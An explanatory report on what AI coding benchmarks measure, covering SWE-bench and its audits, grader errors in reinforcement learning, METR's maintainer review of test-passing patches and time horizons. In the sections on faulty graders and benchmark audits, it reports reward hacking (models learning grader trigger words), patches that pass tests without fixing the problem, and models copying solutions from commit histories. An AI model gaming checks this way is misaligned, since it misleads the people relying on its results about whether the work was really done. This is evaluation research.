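# What AI benchmarks measure, what they miss, and how developers report the difference

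## What makes an AI ability easy or hard to measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A system attempts every task, a grader marks each attempt correct or incorrect, and the score is the share of correct attempts. The grader can be a computer program, a person or another AI model (a "model judge").

AI developers report progress mostly through such scores. Many appear in a launch post, the company's announcement of a new model, often in a table beside competing models' scores. A system card, the longer document that comes with the model, describes the model's tests and risks. Some developers also write risk reports, which explain how dangerous they think their models are and why they consider their precautions sufficient. Executives make claims in interviews too, sometimes about whole jobs rather than particular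 tests.

Benchmarks can score only work that someone has found a practical way to grade, and a lot of valuable work doesn't allow that. Bug fixes are easy to grade because a program can quickly check whether the failing tests now pass, but no program can settle whether an essay is worth reading.

### From task to percentage

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez et al., 2023) is a benchmark built from ordinary bug fixes in popular open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report problems publicly in "issues", and developers submit changes that fix them in "pull requests". Each task uses an issue whose fix the project had already accepted. The AI system gets the text of the issue and the code as it was just before the fix, and has to write a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs the tests.

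Two groups of tests decide the result. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human developer's fix is in, so they serve as a proxy for the problem the user reported. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes how the builders ran each candidate task before admitting it, to confirm that its fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. A patch counts as resolving the task only if it passes every test in both groups, and otherwise it scores zero.

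The full SWE-bench set has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, according to *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025), and a system's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. In the Java version, *SWE-bench-java* (2024), one system resolved 9 of 91 tasks, for a score of 9.89%.

Automated tests can grade a code patch without anyone reading it, which keeps costs low, but they check only what their writers thought of. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of the developers' tests on patches that had passed the benchmark, which had used only the test files changed by the original fix. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches turned out to be wrong.

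Essays explaining to a general reader why a city's rents doubled have no answer key or test suite. An evaluator can pay people to read them, ask a model to judge them, or write a rubric, which is a list of criteria ("names the main cause", "makes no false claim about wages") that a grader marks one by one. The rubric produces a percentage that looks like the coding score in a table, but the percentage depends on who chose the criteria and who applied them.

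Both choices can go wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic graders. One of those studies tested 18 model judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, and their balanced accuracy (where guessing gives 50%) ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Another study trained a model against a rubric applied by a strong judge, but judges who did not use the rubric preferred the base model on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had evidently left out something that made the answers good, and a better judge applying the same rubric would not have fixed that.

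### Why some work resists checking

Checking a finished sudoku takes seconds, much less time than solving one. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap "asymmetry of verification" in a July 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer, for reasons that are best considered separately.

Checking an answer may take a lot of work. Wei's example is an essay full of factual statements, which can take longer to fact-check than to write. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Money solves much of this problem, especially if it is spent in advance on an answer key or a thorough test suite, because checking each attempt then takes almost no work. SWE-bench works because the projects' own developers had already written the tests.

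An ability can also be hard to measure because the outcome arrives late. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, such as Wei's example of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a general population takes years. Business strategies and long-range forecasts have the same problem. A grader who marks a strategy memo on the day it arrives is judging how plausible it sounds. Extra money helps less with these delays, since hiring more doctors doesn't make a five-year trial finish sooner.

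The essay *LLM verification* (2025) separates properties whose ground truth is human judgement, which take little effort to verify, from properties whose ground truth lies in the world, which take a lot. For example, a reader can tell whether an explanation is clear, but someone has to test a new glue to find out whether it holds.

Human judgement is often harder than that distinction suggests, because competent judges disagree. Two good editors may rank the same pair of essays in opposite orders. Averaging over a large panel gives a stable number, but that number measures the panel's taste, and a different panel would give a different number.

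An ability is hardest to measure when no one can state the goal in advance. *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, an online essay whose title refers to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a hypothetical AI that gives a buyer a mathematical proof that one fridge is the best choice by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer can't check the proof, because that means knowing whether its assumptions describe those values correctly, and people don't understand their own values that well. A test-builder would probably measure what can be written down instead, such as price, width and energy use. The score would be accurate about those features, but the fridge with the highest score could still be the wrong one for the buyer.

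### Training on what can be checked

How easily an ability can be measured matters beyond testing, because developers also use automatic graders to train models. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In an earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences rated the first model's answers, and the first model was rewarded for high ratings. The newer method replaces the second model with a check, such as whether the final number matches the answer key or whether the program passes its tests.

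Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out the training loop in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
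4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a model writes 16 answers and 4 are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of roughly +1.7 and each wrong one roughly −0.6. The update pushes the model toward what it did in the four right answers, and no human has to write a solution for it to copy.

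If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that for coding agents such groups carry no training signal from the reward, even when some failed attempts involved much better debugging than others. So the method works on tasks that a model already sometimes solves. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical analysis, it cannot create a kind of solution that the model never produces.

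Within that limit, the gains can be very large. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an early case. The company trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, and rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek reports that the model did poorly in broader areas such as writing because its training had focused narrowly on reasoning tasks.

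For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company did use learned reward models on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets reward without doing what its designers wanted.

Wei had a general claim to make about this pattern, which he calls "verifier's law". The ease of training an AI to do a task, he argues, is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable:

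- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the check tracks real quality closely;
- it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

The training loop gives the claim a believable mechanism, since each property provides more learning signal per hour. The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because there are almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare against. Wei notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but also that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record fits verifier's law, but it would fit equally well if AI had improved at everything and people had measured only part of that improvement. The word "proportional" also overstates the law's precision, since nobody has a unit of verifiability. How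 uneven AI abilities turn out to be depends heavily on whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to other tasks, which the law doesn't settle.

### When the grader is wrong

Real graders make two kinds of mistake. A false positive accepts a bad answer, and a false negative rejects a good one.

A perfect grader gives every good answer 1 and every bad answer 0, so the difference in expected reward is 1. If the grader is wrong 30% of the time on both good and bad answers, a good answer gets the reward with probability 0.7 and a bad answer with probability 0.3, so the difference shrinks to 0.4. In general, the difference equals 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

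In the group with 4 right answers and 12 wrong ones, this grader will on average accept 2.8 of the right answers and 3.6 of the wrong ones, so most of the answers it rewards are wrong. Training can still work, because each right answer is more likely to be accepted than each wrong one, and this difference adds up over many groups. Rad and colleagues derive that, when errors are random, the model still learns if J is above zero, but more slowly. At zero the rewards carry no information, and below zero training makes the model worse. In their experiments with a small model writing Python code, training switched from helping to harming where the theory predicts.

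If the error rates are known, they can be used to correct the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, subtract the false-positive rate from each reward and divide by J. With the numbers above, an accepted answer then counts as 1.75 and a rejected one as −0.75, which brings the average back to 1 for good answers and 0 for bad ones. This correction makes the rewards noisier, and it assumes that mistakes don't depend on what the answer says.

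Even random errors can do harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 75.85% on a set of mathematics problems when trained with clean rewards and 72.02% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that error rate and the theory predicts at most a delay.

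Grading errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and set the grader to accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving at 64.3% correct, compared with 85.6% with an accurate grader. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The grader's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of these failures, because a trigger word that is rare at first can still come to dominate the model's answers.

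This also happens without rigging. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which a model judge tended to approve answers that opened with reasoned-sounding text. By the end, 94.26% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Graders err at different rates and in different directions depending on what they check. In one comparison the survey cites, a rule-based checker for mathematics problems wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.9. A model judge on the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.5. Tests on code can also be too lenient. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that professional developers vetted, an attacker who kept trying found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests.

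Essays and other open-ended work mostly have to be graded by judges, so the tasks that are hardest to grade also tend to have the graders that a model can most easily fool. The evidence on how this affects training is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### What else separates a score from an ability

Even with a sound grader, a score can mislead once a benchmark saturates, meaning that the top models score so high that it no longer separates them or shows where their ability ends. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker says that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones may last a year or two.

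Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, which makes a test of skill partly a test of memory. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public mathematics set, and correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.60% of them. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.80%. The evidence is often less direct. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a best score of 19.25% on newly collected coding tasks, while the same approach reached 43.20% on the older public set. Either memorised answers or harder new tasks would explain such a gap.

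A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test, so a score always reflects both the model and the harness. *SWE-bench-java* acknowledges that its harness was set up "rather hastily", without the working environment being configured for every task, and that this may have lowered the results.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. A coding benchmark may consist mostly of clearly specified problems because those are practical to collect and grade. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that if vaguer problems are harder for AI even when they take a person equally long, the score will overstate how well the system does on real work. Pass-or-fail grading can instead understate a system's ability. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes how successive models can get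 steadily closer to a usable result on a hard-to-verify task while all still fail, so the score stays near zero for years and then jumps.

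## SWE-bench Verified: code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

The original SWE-bench often tested systems unfairly. Some tests rejected correct fixes, some issue descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, and some test results depended on the operating system. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts this history and explains why the company abandoned the new set 18 months later. SWE-bench Verified kept the original grading method, with the tests hidden from the model.

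Most of the tasks are small. The engineers who vetted them estimated that someone who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the human fixes changed an average of 5 lines in the under-15-minute group and 14 in the next. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. The vetting removed issues with vague descriptions, although working engineers often get vague requests.

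### The score in launch posts

SWE-bench Verified scores soon became standard in launch posts. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited the benchmark to show their models' progress. In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 post, the best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%.

A rise of six points is hard to interpret because companies didn't all run the same tasks. Some left out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their own machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while later Anthropic releases used all 500. A model that scored 75% on 477 tasks would score about 71.6% on all 500 if it failed the 23 missing ones. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch itself leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that this would change one model's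 score by only 0.1 points.

Changing the harness can change a model's score by more than the best score improved in six months. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. A version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a different harness.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines whether a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified can resolve 60% of the issues in real open-source projects ("PR" is short for pull request). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one maintains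 pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the models' test scores on those 95 closely match their scores on the full set.

The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR took them from runs that Epoch AI had already done, removed leftover debugging files, and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time. The maintainers then reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI, though they may have recognized some from patterns common in AI-written code.

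Unlike in ordinary review, the maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favours the models because missing tests would normally be a reason to send a patch back.

Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. In the main analysis, METR counted every failing patch as rejected. To check this assumption, maintainers reviewed the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue.

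Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR checked how often they would reject a good patch by including 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, among the patches they reviewed. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of these. Most of the rest seem to have been close, since the maintainers rated around 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

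METR then divided each model's result by the human baseline of 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. This doesn't change the test scores, because all of the human patches pass the tests.

This adjustment substantially narrows the gap between passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers. Across the five models, roughly 57% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have merged roughly 22%. METR gives the exact gap as 34.9 percentage points. Dividing the 22% by 0.68 raises it to just under a third and reduces the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after allowing for inconsistent reviewers, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

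The baseline acceptance rate for human patches comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error estimates don't include its uncertainty. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 17 and 30 points, so there is little doubt that it exists. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The adjusted scores were still roughly half of the test scores.

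The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some reasons concerned code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. The more serious reasons were that a patch broke other code, or that it didn't fix the reported problem at all despite passing the tests written for that problem.

The mix of reasons for failure changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and failed at the core task. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but many attempts that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on nearly as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

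### Whether the gap is growing

METR also compared how fast test scores and maintainer acceptance improved, by fitting a straight line to each across the five models' release dates. Maintainer acceptance grew 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

The result also depends heavily on which data are included. The table gives METR's estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number in the last column means maintainer acceptance grew faster than test scores.

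| Analysis | Test score minus maintainer acceptance, in points | How much more slowly acceptance grew, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
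| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The middle column is positive and several standard errors from zero in every row. The last column is less consistent. The state-of-the-art row leaves out GPT-5, and with only four models left, the difference of 4.1 points is much smaller than its standard error. For scikit-learn, the sign reverses. The gap for pytest is more than twice the gap for scikit-learn, which shows how much a reviewer or a project can matter. Only one maintainer reviewed pytest code, so there is no way to know whether the project or the reviewer is strict.

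METR found the same pattern when it converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR considers this gap robust. Its confidence interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 to 2 months, too wide to support any conclusion about pace.

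Some people nevertheless looked for a trend in the merge rates. In the discussion of an online post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one commenter objected that the sequence of models mixes flagship and mid-sized models. The commenter also objected that the sequence stops just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when most people noticed a jump in quality. The second objection relies on an impression rather than a measurement, but METR also acknowledges that newer models might give different results.

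### What a chance to revise would change

METR says it isn't claiming to have found a capability limit, meaning something these models couldn't do however people used them. Each agent (a model that works through a task on its own with tools) had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments. Human contributors usually get feedback and try again, and the human patches in the baseline were the final versions that projects had merged. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. It also lists the single harness, the age of the issues and the missing automatic checks as limitations, and warns that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of the code.

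An earlier pilot, METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from a trial in which experienced developers had worked more slowly with AI. The agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

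That zero is hard to compare with the March result. Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and if half of all passing patches were mergeable, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in 16. The pilot's standard was also stricter. A patch had to be free of all five kinds of fault that METR looked for, including inadequate tests, which the March maintainers overlooked. All four passing patches had inadequate tests. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. The changes were also far larger, with the human versions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the March sample.

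METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of those four patches mergeable. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average over the tasks, so about a third of the work remained. METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made them hadn't written the original fixes.

When people can revise an agent's work, they merge most of it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 pull requests that agents opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. Projects merged about 81% of them. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer had reviewed the code, made any needed fixes and merged it. The 81% includes the developer's repairs, so it doesn't contradict METR's finding. The developers had also often chosen the tasks themselves, and nobody checked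 their decisions blind.

Merging is also an imperfect standard. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human merges needed a fix, about 15% of agent merges would. The agent that opened the original pull request also supplied 69.6% of the fixes.

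Acceptance also varies with the kind of work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at pull requests meant to make software run faster and found that projects merged 41% of those from agents and 80% of those from humans. The researchers measured 30 of the merged changes and found that 18 delivered the speed-up by their criterion, while 9 showed no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown whether the change worked.

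### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

METR's maintainers mostly looked at patches that the tests had accepted. OpenAI's February 2026 audit instead looked at the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

They judged at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too broad and checked for behaviour not mentioned in the issue. A further 5.1% had other faults.

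One of the narrow cases comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for a diagram feature to read type hints, labels that state what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that is not named in the issue. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name will fail before any tests run. In a wide case from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three issues that the human developer fixed in one pull request, but the benchmark's task description includes only one of them.

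The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected for being hard. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 after examining 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. If no system could legitimately pass the 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best reported score.

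Some models passed such tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the human fix and had up to 15 turns to draw out details from the other model, while a judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed. Another judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. Each of the three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Given a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected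 code for a username check in Django, including the line numbers.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". That goes further than the evidence, because the audit shows that models had seen some of the answers but doesn't estimate how many points this added to anyone's score. METR also notes that Anthropic's models had led on the test for most of its history, so OpenAI was judging a test on which a competitor had usually done better. However, some of the most damaging examples involve OpenAI's own model, and anyone can check the `get_annotation` case because the tasks are public. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

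### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks and the same two groups of tests. According to *What is SWE-bench Pro?*, a guide from Verdent, which sells coding tools, the benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

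In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two parallel reviews then covered the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents ran the code and investigated each task before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

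The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. It could also be lower, if the reviewers were too quick to call ambiguous tasks broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who independently audited the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That range excludes tasks that are broken because they are too easy.

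OpenAI found overly strict tests, prompts that left out requirements, and misleading prompts. It also found a fault that the February audit hadn't counted, which was that some tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-based review.

The top score also suggests that passes on broken tasks are common. A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. With the engineers' count of 249, the minimum is 105. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests or lucky guesses at unstated requirements. Models could also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial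 Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### Why tests err in both directions

OpenAI attributes the problem to how the tests were written. Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one specific change. They may test for a function name because they know the function exists, and they don't test for readability because a colleague will read the code. When a benchmark applies those tests to someone else's patch, a correct patch can fail because it names the function differently (a false negative), and an unreadable patch can pass (a false positive).

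False negatives limit how high a model can score honestly, while false positives let scores rise without the code becoming more usable. A model that scores 75% might be losing points on tasks it solved and gaining points on patches that a maintainer would reject. Even if these errors offset each other numerically, neither can be detected from the total.

The studies differ on how common false negatives are, but they also used different samples and standards. METR found one issue in 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch, while OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks in 500, mostly with tests that were too demanding. METR's sample was small, wasn't random and came from three projects. OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests would reject working code, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge the patch.

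Even with OpenAI's figures, METR's gap would probably remain. If 16.4% of METR's tasks were flawed in this way, the tests could at most have rejected working code from every model on all of those tasks. The maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate for test-passing patches was a little over half, so accepting these patches at the same rate would add about 9 points to the maintainers' total and shrink the gap from 24 points to about 15. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the models are unlikely to have solved every flawed task.

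### Results with 2026 models

METR had not repeated the maintainer study by November 2026, judging by *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates. The newest model in the study is still Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Other groups have tested 2026 models on related questions, but none of these tests had maintainers review patches blind.

FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, comes closest to measuring whether maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote down in advance what would make them accept or refuse a patch. A patch scores zero if it fails any of the criteria they call "blockers". Otherwise, it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets,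 including some for style and readability.

Programs check some criteria and a model judge checks others. One check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. This would catch the empty tests that *Merged, Not Measured* found. In another check, a model adapts the reference tests to the names the agent chose, so that a naming mismatch like `get_annotation` doesn't cause a good patch to fail.

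In one task, the agent has to route every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the message would split in two, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

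At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These scores aren't comparable to METR's because Cognition chose hard tasks, while SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of quick fixes, and because they are weighted marks, not shares of patches accepted. Cognition also doesn't report how the same patches would have scored on ordinary tests alone, so there is no gap between the two scores to compare with METR's.

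Cognition has a commercial interest in its coding benchmark, FrontierCode, and keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, which makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to check. In its announcement, Cognition claims an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro in one place, and 81% fewer misclassifications, counting both false positives and false negatives, in another. Epoch AI's page on a later version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

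The SWE-CI benchmark looks at what happens to code over many changes. According to Journal du Net's *Dette technique*, researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba gave models an old version of a real Python project and had them bring it up to the current version over as many as 20 rounds. The two versions were an average of 233 days of development apart. A messy early change makes later ones harder, so the benchmark penalises some shortcuts that a test of a single bug fix would miss. Claude Opus 4.6 got through 76% of the tasks without breaking anything that already worked, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 and 23% for GPT-5.2. Most of the 18 models did so in fewer than 20%. The jump between the two Opus models fits the impression that code quality improved around then, but the researchers scored the results with their own formula, and a maintainer might still have rejected the code.

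## METR's time horizon and studies of working developers

METR is best known for a chart that plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8 when maintainers rather than automated tests graded its work. Horizons are measured in human working time, so the chart can include both GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, and models that do work a programmer would need a day to finish. A benchmark percentage can't cover that range, because any test that GPT-2 could partly pass is far too easy for its successors.

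Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including calls by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From stopwatch to curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a trading-strategy tester run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. The longest take up to 30 hours. A program scores every attempt.

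For all but the shortest tasks, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed them doing the work. It keeps only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set rely on such estimates.

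The AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so that a large group of them can't dominate the result.

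In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, was 25 minutes. These horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

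Many jobs need more reliability than that, but METR can't measure time horizons at those higher levels. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

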